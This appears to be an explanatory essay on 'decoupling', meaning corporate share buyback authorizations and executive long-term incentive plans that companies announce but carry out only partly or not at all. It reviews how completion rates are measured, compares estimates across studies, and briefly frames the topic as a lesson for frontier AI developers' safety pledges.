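# Corporate programs announced but not carried out: how to measure them, explain them and apply the lessons to AI safety pledges

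## Announced programs and decoupling: the basic ideas

Companies often announce programs that they later carry out only in part, or never start. A board may authorize the company to buy back its own shares, after which the company buys few of them, or it may adopt a new executive pay plan and never make an award under it. Sociologists use *decoupling* to mean a lasting gap between a policy an organization has formally adopted and what it does. Share buybacks and executive pay plans are well suited to studying decoupling because researchers with access to company filings can compare the announcement with the result.

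Palantir, an American maker of data-analysis software, is a recent case. On August 7, 2023, the company announced that its board had authorized it to buy back up to $1.0 billion of its Class A common stock (Palantir, 2023). Management would decide when and how much to buy, based partly on whether the company achieved another profitable quarter. *Palantir raises revenue target on AI boost, announces share buyback* (Mehta, 2023), a Reuters article from the same day, reported that the company had said it would buy back shares worth up to $1 billion. *Palantir (PLTR) Stock Buyback History*, a page on the stock-data site TickerLeague, lists buybacks of zero for 2023 and $64.2 million for 2024. By the end of 2024, almost seventeen months after the announcement, Palantir had therefore spent roughly 6 percent of the authorized amount.

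Palantir broke no promise, since "up to $1.0 billion" allows for buying none. Mehta also noted that the share price had nearly tripled since January, and a manager who thinks the price is too high has a legitimate reason to wait. Still, many people who read that the company would buy back its shares would have expected it to buy more. Calculating the shortfall takes one division, but interpreting it is much harder.

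### Where the idea of decoupling comes from

The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by Meyer and Rowan, two Stanford sociologists who had studied schools. They distinguished an organization's formal structure (its offices, programs, stated goals and policies) from its day-to-day work. Scholars at the time usually explained formal structure as a way to coordinate work efficiently, but field researchers kept finding rules that people ignored and decisions that nobody implemented. Meyer and Rowan proposed that organizations also adopt structures that the surrounding society regards as proper, whether or not these help the work. A company puts up No Smoking signs partly to avoid looking negligent, and the signs serve that purpose even if nobody enforces them. Meyer and Rowan called such shared beliefs about proper organization "myths" because people take them for granted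 without checking whether they help the work.

An organization that conforms to accepted rules gains legitimacy, which brings it money and protection. Lenders lend more readily, agencies renew funding, and courts are slower to find negligence. But general rules can fit an organization's particular work badly, and different audiences want conflicting things. Meyer and Rowan considered several responses and found a drawback in each. An organization can refuse to conform, but then it loses support. It can shut itself off from outsiders, but it depends on them. It can admit that its structure does not fit its work, but that destroys the legitimacy it sought. It can promise reform, but that concedes that the present structure is wrong.

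Decoupling avoids these costs. The organization keeps the policy, lets people do the work as circumstances require, and keeps inspection light. Outsiders still assume that the policy works, internal disputes are fewer, and the organization can draw support from groups that would otherwise quarrel over what it does. In this account, accrediting agencies, trustees and governments tend to help by accepting an organization's credentials at face value, since close inspection signals distrust and may turn up something awkward.

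Meyer and Rowan's theory fits share buybacks imperfectly. They had in mind schools and hospitals, where committed staff did real work behind the formal structure, so they judged the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". An unused buyback has no such work behind it, and the money stays in the company under the control of the people who did not spend it, which makes the question of who gains from inaction more pressing than it was for a school. The theory also fits best where outsiders find results hard to judge, as with teaching, but outsiders can easily count shares.

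In 2012, Bromley and Powell divided decoupling into policy–practice decoupling, where managers do not carry out a policy, and means–ends decoupling, where they carry it out but it does little for its purpose. An announced buyback with no purchases is policy–practice decoupling. A completed buyback that leaves shareholders no better off would be means–ends decoupling, and counting the repurchased shares would not reveal it. Schnyder (2018), in *Investigating New Types of "Decoupling"*, builds on this distinction and also separates a company's neglect of its own policy from its neglect of a national law. Unused buybacks and pay plans are examples of a company neglecting its own policy. When practice later comes to match the policy, researchers call it *recoupling*.

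### How a share repurchase program works

In an open-market repurchase program, a company buys its own shares on the stock market. It then either retires the shares or holds them as treasury stock. Either way, the shares lose their votes and their claim on the company's cash unless the company reissues them (Chen and Obizhaeva 2022, *Stock Buyback Motivations and Consequences*). The remaining shareholders then own a larger part of the business. American companies seldom repurchased shares this way before 1982, because a company trading in its own stock risked a charge of price manipulation. That year the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 10b-18, which protects a company from that liability if its purchases meet conditions on manner, timing, price and volume. A year later, the value of US repurchases had tripled.

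Most firms start a buyback program in much the same way. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) describes how staff draft a written plan, the board approves it, and the company releases parts of it to the press. The plan usually gives a reason for the buyback, the number of shares that the company may buy and the source of the money. It does not say when the company will buy, and it does not oblige the company to buy at all. In effect, the board gives management permission to buy shares, and management may use all, a little or none of it. The completion rate is the share of the announced program that a company carries out within a stated period. One estimate that Chen and Obizhaeva cite puts the median rate in the United States below one half.

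A company that wants to commit itself firmly to buying back shares can make a tender offer or sign an accelerated repurchase contract. In a tender offer, it either offers all shareholders a fixed price for a specified number of shares, or asks them to name the lowest price they would accept and then pays the same price for every share it buys. Under an accelerated repurchase contract, a financial intermediary delivers a specified number of shares at once and later buys shares in the market to cover its position. Most companies instead choose open-market repurchases, which let management decide whether to buy.

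That choice is weak evidence of bad faith. Chen and Obizhaeva cite research finding that companies pay for buybacks largely out of temporary cash flows, while they pay dividends out of cash flows they expect to last. A firm that has had an unusually good year but can't be sure of another has an ordinary business reason to want permission to buy back shares without being obliged to do so.

### How a long-term incentive plan works

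A long-term incentive plan, or LTIP, rewards executives for meeting performance goals over several years. *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) studied plans that give an executive the right to receive shares or cash later, to the extent that the company meets specific profitability goals over three to six years. An executive can exercise a traditional stock option over a long period whether or not the company meets its targets, and the option's value follows the share price, which depends partly on things no manager controls.

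Performance awards come in two forms. A performance share is worth the market price of the stock at the end of the period, while a performance unit is worth a dollar amount the company sets at the start. Suppose a board grants its chief executive 50,000 performance shares tied to a four-year profit goal. If the company meets the goal in full and the stock then trades at $40, she receives shares worth $2 million. If the board had instead granted her 50,000 units at $30 each, she would receive $1.5 million whatever the stock price. If the company misses the goal entirely, she receives nothing from either award.

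Reserving shares, granting awards and paying out are thus separate events, and the grant shows whether the firm is using the plan. If an executive misses a goal and receives no payment, the plan has worked as intended, but an executive who never receives a grant has no pay at risk under the plan, however demanding its goals. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, first studied this split between adopting a plan and using it. Looking back on that work four years later, they reported that many firms had announced new plans and then made no grants, or trivially small ones. In the LTIP studies, *symbolic adoption* means adopting a plan without making grants under it, and *substantive adoption* means adopting a plan and making grants under it.

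### What shareholders wanted in the 1980s

Both programs spread while large American shareholders were demanding proof that managers worked for them. Executives run a company with other people's money and may run it for their own ends, which economists call the agency problem. Its costs include what owners spend on watching managers, what managers spend on reassuring owners, and any loss that remains despite both. Studies had found that pay practices did little to reduce these costs and that directors often lacked the power to monitor executives, which gave shareholders grounds for complaint. Institutional investors, which hold shares for many savers, organized, and two of the groups that Westphal and Zajac name, the Council of Institutional Investors and the United Shareholders Association, date from that decade. These investors called for pay that followed stock performance more closely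 and for boards better able to control management.

LTIPs addressed the complaint about pay, and buybacks addressed a related complaint about cash. The economist Michael Jensen argued in the late 1980s that managers like to hold on to free cash flow, roughly the money left over once a company has funded its worthwhile investments, because they can use it to expand the company, which brings them higher pay and more prestige. Cash spent on a buyback can't be spent on a doubtful acquisition. Investors also read a buyback as a sign that managers thought well of the company's prospects. In the repurchase study, Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized US firms, whose boards adopted 544 repurchase plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the five years before.

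Both reforms take something from executives when a company carries them out. An LTIP makes their pay less certain, and a buyback removes cash that they could have directed elsewhere. Executives avoid these losses if the company announces a program but does not carry it out. Westphal and Zajac add that the announcement alone may prevent measures that executives would like even less, such as their own replacement or tighter control by the board. This motive is plausible, but executives at most large companies share it, so explaining why some firms bought the shares and others did not requires a factor that varies between firms.

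### What the count can and cannot settle

Researchers on decoupling had mostly worked from single cases. In one that Westphal and Zajac cite, Edelman and colleagues (1991) found an affirmative action officer at a small liberal arts college who issued policy statements that satisfied the law while keeping discretion over hiring and promotion. A case like that shows how decoupling happens, but not where it is common or rare. Finding that out requires hundreds of organizations, a policy that means much the same in each, and a practice that can be counted. A school's commitment to good teaching meets neither of the last two requirements. Buybacks and LTIPs are better suited because the board acts on a known date, the terms are written and fairly standard, and company records contain the number of shares the firm bought or granted.

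Legally, a buyback plan without a duty to buy contains no promise, but failing to carry it out can still be decoupling, which requires only that an organization adopt a policy, show it to an audience and not put it into practice. An authorization sets a maximum, and a prudent board may ask for more than it expects to use, so counting every unbought share as a failure overstates the problem. Years without any purchases are stronger evidence of decoupling than a program that stops at 70 percent, and so are consistent differences between firms whose plans have similar terms.

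Counting purchases cannot establish intent. A record of zero purchases looks the same whether the executives never meant to buy, changed their minds when the price rose, or ran out of cash. *Strategic decoupling* means a gap chosen by people who could have carried the program out, while *capacity-constrained failure* means the program stalled because the company lacked money, skill, time or internal agreement. "Decoupling" alone does not imply intent, since in Schnyder's definition organizations may do it consciously or unconsciously. Researchers can get closer to motive by comparing firms. For example, they can test whether companies whose chief executives dominate their boards buy fewer shares than companies with just as much cash and more independent directors. Even a clear answer would describe only a tendency across many firms and would not establish Palantir's reasons.

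The order of the questions matters. The first is what the company promised, which has to be established from the company's own text because permission to spend $1 billion and a plan to spend $1 billion call for different tests. The second is what the company did over a period fixed in advance. With enough such counts, one can look for what predicts the gap between promise and action, and the predictors then help to sort the possible reasons for it. The next question is how the audience responds, because if investors reward the announcement and never check the purchases, executives lose little by not following through. The last is what brings practice back into line, whether disclosure rules, outside scrutiny or something else. The same order works for the safety pledges of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, although the first step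 is harder because a safety pledge need not state a quantity.

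## Measuring how much of a share repurchase program was carried out

Researchers studying American buybacks have reported average completion rates from under half to about four-fifths, partly because they differed in what they counted and for how long. In a hypothetical example, a board announces that its company may buy back up to 10 million shares. The company buys 4 million in the first year, 2 million in the second, 1 million in the third and none in the fourth or fifth. In the third year, it also issues 3 million new shares to staff.

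### From purchases to a completion rate

The company bought 7 million of the 10 million shares, so its gross completion rate is 70 percent. Its share count fell by only 4 million because it also issued shares to staff, so its net rate is 40 percent. The gross rate is the right measure of whether management used the board's permission. The net rate is closer to what a shareholder gained, since it reflects how much each remaining holding grew as a fraction of the company. A low net rate does not necessarily mean the program fell short, because a company that buys shares to give to staff may never have meant to shrink its share count. Simkovic (2007) notes in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* that earlier research had found that companies buy back more shares when their employees hold more options ready to exercise.

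Boards set repurchase limits in shares or in dollars, and the two units give different completion rates once the share price changes. Suppose the stock trades at $50 on the day of the announcement, so a limit of 10 million shares is equivalent to a limit of $500 million. The company then buys 4 million shares in the first year, 2 million in the second and 1 million in the third, which is 70 percent of the share limit. If it pays $50, $60 and $80 a share in those years, it spends $400 million, or 80 percent of the dollar limit. If it pays $50, $40 and $30, it spends $310 million, or 62 percent. A researcher should therefore measure completion in the unit the board used, and treat any conversion between units as a source of error.

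The choice of window matters more. Most authorizations set no timetable, so the researcher has to decide how long to wait. The invented program is 40 percent complete after one year, 60 percent after two and 70 percent after three. If the window is short, a slow buyer looks like a company that ignored its plan. If it is very long, the board gets credit for purchases that had little to do with the original decision. The researcher also needs a rule for companies that disappear before the window ends, such as those taken over by a competitor in the second year.

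Some researchers report an annual rate, which readers can easily mistake for a completion rate. The invented company, whose gross completion was 70 percent, bought 40, 20, 10, 0 and 0 percent of the original 10 million shares in the five years, an average of 14 percent a year. The average rises to about 20 percent if one divides each year's purchases by the shares still available at the start of that year. On that basis, the company bought 4 million of 10 million, 2 million of 6 million, 1 million of 4 million, and nothing in the last two years.

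Companies that exceed their announced limit can distort an average across many companies. Ben-Rephael, Oded and Wohl (2011), in *Do Firms Buy Their Stock at Bargain Prices?*, point out that companies often buy much less or much more than they announced. Take five companies with completion rates of 0, 20, 70, 100 and 310 percent. Their mean is 100 percent, which suggests that companies do what they announce, although two of the five bought a fifth of the shares or less. Capping every rate at 100 percent lowers the mean to 58 percent and leaves the median at 70 percent. Capping makes sense when measuring whether companies carry out their programs, because extra purchases by one company don't make up for a shortfall at another. The spread is still needed alongside the capped mean, because 58 percent could also describe a group of companies that all stopped a little past halfway.

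Rates far above 100 percent often come from renewed programs. Suppose the invented company's board authorizes another 10 million shares at the start of year four, and the company then buys 5 million. Crediting every purchase to the original program gives 12 million shares out of 10 million, or 120 percent. Crediting purchases to the old program until it is full, and then to the new one, gives 100 percent for the old program and 20 percent for the new. Dividing all purchases by the combined authorizations gives 60 percent. A researcher could also drop every company that renews, but this would remove many of the companies that finished quickly, and so would probably lower the average. The problem is common, since Ben-Rephael and colleagues cite earlier work finding that most companies have several programs open at once.

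### Estimating purchases that companies did not report

All of this requires knowing how many shares the company bought. Until 2004, American companies did not have to disclose what they bought under a repurchase program, so researchers usually had to estimate it from other data.

One method estimates the number of shares repurchased each year from the fall in shares outstanding, counting any rise as zero purchases. For the invented company, it gives 4 million shares in the first year, 2 million in the second and none in the third, when the company issued more new shares to staff than it bought back. The total of 6 million implies a completion rate of 60 percent, which matches neither the gross rate nor the net rate. Another method divides the repurchase spending on the cash flow statement by the average share price. If the company spent $80 million during a dip to $80 in a year when the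 stock averaged $100, this method gives 800,000 shares instead of the actual 1 million. Cash flow statements can also combine purchases of common stock with purchases of preferred stock, a separate class of shares that the program does not cover.

These errors are large. Banyi, Dyl and Kahle (2008), in *Errors in estimating share repurchases*, compared the usual estimates with the number of shares companies actually repurchased. The most accurate estimate used Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, and even it was off by more than 30 percent in about 16 percent of cases. They also found that the choice of estimate could change a study's results, and concluded that researchers should use the purchase figures companies now file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to revisit many earlier studies.

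If overestimates and underestimates of this kind cancel out, the mean stays roughly right, though the companies look more different from one another than they are. Errors that run in one direction are worse because they bias the mean. Errors around zero are also worse because they make a company that bought shares appear to have bought none, or the reverse.

In *Essays in Finance*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Choubdaran Varnosfaderani (2025) found both kinds of mistake around zero in more recent Compustat data. He collected quarterly purchases from company filings and compared them with Compustat's own share counts. The two agreed to within 5 percent in 95 percent of cases, much better than older estimates had suggested. In most of the remaining cases, Compustat either had a zero where the company had bought shares or was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The usual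 cause was a misread unit. For example, when a company reported "1,200 thousand shares", Compustat might enter 1,200 shares, which rounds to zero in a database that counts in millions.

Compustat's totals can also include purchases unrelated to a buyback program. When an employee's stock award vests, the employee may hand some of the shares back to cover the tax, and the company's accounts treat this as a repurchase. Companies also take back unvested shares from people who leave. Counting these transactions makes decoupling look rarer than it is. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani calculated that a researcher relying on Compustat would wrongly count as buyers 19 percent of the companies that bought nothing under their program in the first quarter after the announcement.

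### Two very different estimates for the 1980s

The best-known estimate of completion is fairly high. Stephens and Weisbach (1998), in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs*, examined 450 American programs from 1981 to 1990 and found that companies acquired an average of 74 to 82 percent of the announced shares within three years. Like other researchers studying that period, they had to estimate purchases.

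Companies varied widely around that average. By Simkovic's account of the paper, 43 percent of them had bought fewer shares than announced after three years, 10 percent had bought less than a twentieth of the announced number, and some had bought none. The other 57 percent had reached or passed their targets. If the averages and the spread come from the same estimates, those companies contribute at least 57 percentage points to the mean, so the companies that fell short bought, on average, no more than about 40 to 58 percent of what they had announced.

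Westphal and Zajac found much lower figures for an overlapping period. For each year in which a company had a plan outstanding, they divided the shares it bought by the shares available under the plan, and the average was 9 percent. They also calculated how far companies had carried out the plans they adopted in the ten years before the current plan, and that average was about 43 percent.

The 9 percent figure is an annual rate, while the 74 percent figure is cumulative, so the two can't be compared directly. Westphal and Zajac followed each plan for five years, and 9 percent of the original total each year adds up to 45 percent. If "available" meant the shares not yet bought, the five-year total would be about 38 percent. The original total seems the likelier reading, because the average covers 2,720 yearly observations, exactly five for each of the 544 plans, and a plan completed early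 would have had no remaining shares to divide by in its later years. Both results are close to the 43 percent for earlier plans, so Westphal and Zajac's two figures are consistent. Their result of about 45 percent after five years is still well below the 74 percent or more that Stephens and Weisbach found after three, and that difference needs explaining.

The stock market crash of October 1987 may account for part of the gap. According to Simkovic, Stephens and Weisbach left out announcements from the last quarter of 1987. There were 995, compared with 944 in the rest of the decade (the 450 programs behind the averages are presumably those with usable data). Westphal and Zajac's period includes that quarter, and they mention no such exclusion. Companies that announced a buyback to steady a falling share price had less reason to keep buying once the panic ended, so a sample containing many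 of them would have a lower average. But it would take a great many to close the gap. If a third of the 544 plans dated from that quarter and those companies bought only a tenth of the shares they had announced, the remaining plans would average about 63 percent, still well short of 74.

The data sources probably pushed the two estimates further apart. Estimates from company accounts tend to be too high because they include shares bought under overlapping programs or outside any program. Westphal and Zajac used records from the Securities Data Company, a commercial database of corporate transactions, and filled gaps from the financial press. These sources link purchases to programs more closely, but companies did not have to report what they bought, and any purchase missing from both sources would have lowered their estimated completion rate.

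Differences between the companies are harder to assess. Among the firms that Westphal and Zajac studied, the larger ones tended to carry out less of their plans. But Ben-Rephael and colleagues found that among S&P 500 companies between 2004 and 2006, the largest third bought shares in 69 percent of months and the smallest third in 47 percent. Tender offers made up 13 percent of the plans in the Westphal and Zajac sample. They commit a company to buying, so including them should have raised the average and doesn't help to explain the low figure.

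Some of the gap therefore remains unexplained, and resolving it would require applying both methods to the same set of programs. For the 1980s, a range of two-fifths to four-fifths for average completion is safer than either study's estimate alone.

### Completion rates from company filings since 2004

Since the beginning of 2004, American companies have had to disclose their share repurchases month by month in their quarterly and annual reports. According to Ben-Rephael and colleagues, the disclosures include the number of shares bought, the average price, the number bought under a publicly announced program, and the number the company may still buy under it. Researchers no longer need to estimate purchases, because they can use that last figure to calculate the completion rate, which is the original size of the program minus the remaining balance, divided by the original size. They do need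 to check whether the program has changed, because when a board enlarges an existing authorization, the balance rises and completion appears to fall.

Choubdaran Varnosfaderani used these balances to build what he believes is the most comprehensive program-level dataset drawn from SEC filings. It covers 10,112 programs announced by 3,890 companies between 2004 and 2019. He extracted the monthly tables with a script and applied language-processing software to the surrounding text to match purchases with particular programs, which largely deals with the problem of overlapping authorizations. Many companies had not followed the SEC's format, so he corrected those entries by hand.

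| Time since authorization | Mean completed | Median completed | Lowest tenth at or below | Highest tenth at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14% | 12% | 0% | 27% |
| 1 year | 41% | 40% | 0% | 76% |
| 2 years | 51% | 49% | 13% | 87% |
| 3 years | 57% | 56% | 15% | 91% |

Companies do most of their buying early. Average completion rises by 41 percentage points in the first year, 9 in the second and 6 in the third, so extending the window beyond three years would probably add little. The means and medians are close because no company in these data can exceed its authorization by much unless the board changes it. These figures also help explain the estimate in Chen and Obizhaeva's review that the median American program is less than half complete, which is true here after one or two years but not after three.

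An earlier study by Hillert and colleagues (2016), covering 2004 to 2010, had nearly the same results. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani reports that they found average completion of 46 percent after one year, 53 percent after two and 59 percent after three.

Simkovic's own result conflicts with the thesis, although both used the same kind of mandatory disclosure. He followed 365 programs announced in 2004 for 20 months and found average completion of 80.3 percent. Interpolating between the thesis's one-year and two-year means gives roughly 48 percent at 20 months, more than 30 percentage points lower.

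The year 2004 may have been unusual, and 365 programs is a small number next to 10,112. The way the thesis selects programs may also have skewed its averages. Its summary table covers "all programs active during that period". If a program stopped being active once the company had used it up, the most successful programs would drop out of the later rows, and the averages would be too low. There is some reason to suspect this, because only about one program in ten was more than 91 percent complete after three years, whereas Stephens and Weisbach found that more than half of companies had reached their targets by then. Another selection rule probably pushes the averages up. He kept only companies with analyst forecasts for the four years after the announcement, which excludes many that went bankrupt or left the stock exchange, and companies in financial trouble are unlikely to have bought back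 much stock.

Set side by side, the averages look like this:

| Study | Programs | Source of purchase data | Window | Average completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephens and Weisbach | 450, from 1981–1990 | Estimates | 3 years | 74–82% |
| Westphal and Zajac | 544, from 1986–1990 | Commercial database and press | 5 years | About 45%, calculated from 9% a year |
| Simkovic | 365, from 2004 | Company filings | 20 months | 80% |
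| Hillert and colleagues | 2004–2010 | Company filings | 3 years | 59% |
| Choubdaran Varnosfaderani | 10,112, from 2004–2019 | Company filings | 3 years | 57% |

In both of the largest program-level datasets built from filings, companies had bought an average of a little under 60 percent of their authorizations after three years. That is the most useful benchmark for recent American programs, though it may be somewhat low if finished programs are missing from the data. A company that has bought 60 percent of its authorization after three years is therefore about average, and its record gives no particular reason to suspect that management never meant to buy.

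### Programs with no purchases at all

The percentage of companies that buy back no shares depends heavily on the period measured, though not on caps, prices or the treatment of new shares issued to staff. Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2016), whose study CFA Institute (2016) summarized, examined programs from 1985 to 2012. According to Choubdaran Varnosfaderani, they found that 24 percent of announcing companies bought no shares in the fiscal year of the announcement. If that year ends in December, this means almost a full year without purchases for a company that announced in January, but only a few weeks for one that announced in late November.

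Simkovic cites a 2004 working paper by Bhattacharya and Dittmar in which 27 percent of the 2,297 companies that announced programs between 1985 and 1995 had bought nothing within four years. That share is higher than others found within a single fiscal year, which is odd because the share of any one group with no purchases can only fall over time. The two samples cover different periods, and later companies may have been more diligent. Errors in the pre-2004 purchase data are at least as likely an explanation, because the older methods easily miss purchases.

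Filings since 2004 suggest a lower share. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani reports in his introduction that 14 percent of companies had made no purchases after one year, but his description of the data gives 10 percent. His percentiles show only that at least a tenth of programs had no purchases by then, which is consistent with 14 percent. The 10 percent figure may be a loose reading of the tenth percentile. After two years, the program at the tenth percentile was 13 percent complete, so fewer than one in ten still had no purchases. The true share could be slightly higher if boards had cancelled some unused programs by then and those programs no longer counted as active.

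Ben-Rephael and colleagues found that 54 of 470 companies in the S&P 500, or 11 percent, reported no repurchases between 2004 and 2006. Some of the 54 may never have announced a program, so this figure is not the share of announced programs that were not carried out. Measuring that rate requires starting with the announcements and following each company for the same length of time. Palantir, for example, would count as having made no purchases under the fiscal-year test, but not with a two-year window.

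## Checking whether an executive incentive plan was ever used

A researcher can often tell from a single filing whether a company is using an incentive plan, but needs years of filings to check a buyback. American companies describe new plans in the proxy statement, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting, and they normally report the first grants in the same statement.

### From the proxy statement to a count

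Westphal and Zajac (1998) ran this check on 408 large and medium-sized US companies, looking for plans adopted between 1985 and 1991. They started with the section of the proxy statement that describes a new plan. They excluded plans that offered only restricted stock, because its payout does not depend on how the company performs.

Westphal and Zajac then checked whether each plan was new by comparing the statements from before and after its adoption date, and excluded amendments and updates to older plans. Suppose a company has granted performance shares since 1980 and rewrites its plan in 1986. Someone who reads only the 1986 statement may record a new adoption with grants, although the executives' pay has hardly changed.

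The number of shares that the plan reserves for awards is also worth recording, because it shows how large the grants are relative to the plan. In their 2001 study of buybacks, Westphal and Zajac divided the shares granted under each LTIP by the shares reserved and subtracted the result from one. If a plan reserves 600,000 shares and the company grants 60,000, the decoupling score is 0.9. But a reserve may have to cover several years of awards. If the company grants 60,000 shares every year, it is using its plan steadily, yet it scores 0.9 after one year and 0.5 after five. The ratio also works poorly for performance units, because a company can pay them in cash without using any reserved shares.

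Checking whether the company granted any shares or units at all avoids both problems, and the 1998 study used this test. The last step is to check later years for grants too. Westphal and Zajac looked from the year of adoption to the end of their study period, and found that every company that ever made grants made its first ones when it adopted the plan. They thought this unsurprising, because a company that means to use a plan has no obvious reason to wait.

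That result is firmer for the older plans. The data ended in 1992, so they cover about seven years of a plan adopted in 1985 but only about one year of a plan adopted in 1991. Still, if companies sometimes waited two or three years to make grants, late grants should have appeared under some of the older plans, and none did.

The yes-or-no test is weakest where grants are small. Among companies that made grants, the grants averaged 26 percent of total pay and ranged from 2 to 93 percent. A chief executive who gets only 2 percent of her pay from the plan has little reason to change her behavior, but her company still counts as a substantive adopter. The number of symbolic adoptions is therefore a lower bound on the number of plans that did little to tie pay to performance.

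### How many plans went unused

Companies made grants under 95 of the 197 plans in the 1998 study and left the other 102, or 52 percent, unused. Three years later, Westphal and Zajac put the unused share at 54 percent for plans adopted between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. The two figures are not independent, because the periods overlap and the later paper cites the earlier one as a source for its figure. Even so, companies left LTIPs unused far more often than buybacks, where the highest estimate of the share of companies that bought nothing was 27 percent.

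Westphal and Zajac first documented the practice in a 1994 study of 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. They examined adoption and use as separate outcomes, which kept them from mistaking unused plans for reforms. They looked for political causes inside the company and institutional causes outside it.

A separate study of use can include only companies that have adopted a plan, and these are not a random sample. A powerful chief executive may be able to stop an unwelcome plan before the board votes on it. Companies that adopt a plan despite having such an executive may therefore be mostly those under unusually heavy pressure from shareholders. Unless researchers also measure that pressure, they can't separate its effect on use from the effect of the executive's power.

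### Powerful chief executives and poor results

The 1994 study found that companies were particularly likely to leave their plans unused if they had powerful chief executives or had performed poorly. In 1998, Westphal and Zajac interpreted the unused plans at companies with powerful chief executives as concessions in form only, because an unused plan doesn't put the chief executive's pay at risk.

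Companies with powerful chief executives used their incentive plans less, which is easier to explain if the executives who would bear the risk influence whether the plans are used. Research that Westphal and Zajac cite had found that incentives and board monitoring are substitutes, since either can keep managers working for shareholders. But if companies chose between them according to need, those with weak boards would depend most on incentive pay and would use their plans more.

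Approaching retirement, as well as self-protection, could explain why powerful chief executives use their plans less often. Researchers often treat long tenure as a sign of a chief executive's power, and an executive with long tenure may be close to retirement. An award that pays out after three to six years would then make little sense for her or for the company. Comparing powerful chief executives of different ages would help to test this, because if retirement is the reason, the younger ones should use their plans about as often as anyone else.

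The result for poor performance is harder to interpret. Shareholders of a struggling company have more reason to demand reform, so its managers have more to gain from announcing a plan. The same managers may also doubt that they will meet profit goals and prefer not to have their pay depend on them. Both reasons fit strategic decoupling. But directors may instead not want to give new awards to executives who have had several bad years, in which case the lack of grants would reflect the board's control over management. This explanation does not easily account for why the board adopted the plan, since a board that thought its executives undeserving could have waited before approving a new one.

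### Early and late adopters

The 1994 study also found that early adopters were more likely than later ones to use their plans to align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders. Later adopters may have mainly wanted the legitimacy that a plan brought. In this account, the first companies adopt a practice because it solves a problem. Once many have it, a company without it starts to look negligent, so even companies that see no use for the practice adopt it.

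Researchers have found similar sequences elsewhere. Staw and Epstein (2000) cite work showing that technical reasons for adopting an innovation predict early adoption better than late adoption. *The Sequence of Isomorphism* (*Administration & Society*, 2021), which compared two surveys on quality management in higher education and health care, found that early adopters were more likely to have practical reasons and late adopters were more likely to be following expectations. *Customization Or Conformity?*, a study of total quality management in more than 2,700 US hospitals, found that early adopters adapted the program to make their work more efficient, while later ones gained legitimacy by adopting its standard form. The later hospitals still put a program in place, so late adoption need not lead to non-use.

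A simpler explanation is that the companies with the most to gain from LTIPs adopted them first, and later adopters didn't use theirs because they had less need of them. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) argue more generally that how well a practice fits an organization helps to predict when the organization adopts it and in what form. They count cultural and political fit as well as technical fit.

Low need can explain why a company made no grants, but not why it adopted the plan. A board that sees no use for an LTIP can skip drafting one, unless it expects to gain something from having the plan on paper. The simpler explanation therefore still has to include a motive for adoption, such as the pursuit of legitimacy.

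The evidence also fits poorly with the idea that companies left plans unused because they had little need for them. Non-use was most common at companies with poor results and powerful chief executives, whose shareholders seem to have had the most reason to want pay tied to performance. Companies also don't seem to have replaced unused plans with other ways of controlling management. Westphal and Zajac found in 1998 that symbolic adoption was less common at companies that adopted another long-term incentive plan or strengthened the board in the same year or the next. If companies had been using these changes as replacements, symbolic adoption should have been more common there.

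None of this evidence compares early and late adopters directly. Late adopters may have had less need for incentive plans, for instance because their chief executives already owned so much stock that further incentives would have added little. Testing this would require measuring each company's need before adoption and checking whether late adopters with a clear need also left their plans unused. Shareholder pressure also grew during the 1980s, so late adopters faced more of it, which makes the comparison harder. Lack of time to make grants is a less likely explanation for unused plans, because the companies in the 1998 study that used their plans did so immediately.

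The published counts do little to support the timing result. The plans from 1985 to 1991 belong to the later part of the period behind the 54 percent figure, so more of them would be expected to go unused, but the share was slightly lower. If a quarter of the plans in the longer period were early ones, and companies left a third of those unused, the overall figure would reach 54 percent only if 61 percent of the later plans also went unused, compared with the 52 percent that Westphal and Zajac counted. Chance and differences between the samples could account for the gap. But early and late adopters may also have differed only modestly, and the timing result deserves less weight than the result for powerful chief executives, which does not depend on a trend over time.

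### How companies justified their plans

Companies often gave shareholders a reason for a new plan. Zajac and Westphal (1995), in *Accounting for the Explanations of CEO Compensation*, studied these reasons in 15 years of proxy statements. Companies that gave an agency explanation presented the plan as a way to make managers serve shareholders, by tying the chief executive's pay more closely to shareholders' wealth. Companies that gave a human resource explanation presented it as a way to keep scarce leadership talent. More than 90 percent of the companies that gave a reason used only these two explanations, separately or together.

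The aluminum producer Alcoa gave the agency explanation in 1988. Its board had decided to "place an increasing share of management's overall compensation at risk", on the advice of a committee made up entirely of outside directors. The company listed stock options, performance shares and bonuses together, so a shareholder couldn't tell from the passage alone how much of the pay would depend on long-term goals.

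The human resource explanation was most common early in the 15 years, while the agency explanation became the most common for plans adopted in the 1980s. This shift could have been honest if companies in the 1980s had also changed what their plans did. The two purposes are compatible, and *Are long-term incentive plans an effective and efficient way of motivating senior executives?*, a later article on LTIPs, lists both among the plans' main objectives.

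Zajac and Westphal checked this by comparing the wording with the terms. If the agency explanation described a real difference, the plans that came with it should have differed financially from the rest, for example by putting more pay at risk, but they did not. Westphal and Zajac later cited this as evidence that the choice of language was largely symbolic. The 1995 paper concluded more moderately that the explanations reflected both substance and symbolism. Both conclusions can hold if a company's wording depended partly on its real circumstances, such as its economic position or the makeup of its board, but not on the terms of the plan.

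Readers also can't tell much from the wording about whether a company used its plan, which can be checked with the figures in the 1998 study. Westphal and Zajac gave two doctoral students and an undergraduate a short summary of agency theory and asked them whether the agency explanation appeared anywhere in each proxy statement. The coders agreed 95 percent of the time.

| Explanation in the proxy statement | Plans with grants | Plans without grants | Share unused |
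|---|---|---|---|
| Agency explanation | 44 | 53 | 55% |
| Another explanation or none | 51 | 49 | 49% |
| All plans | 95 | 102 | 52% |

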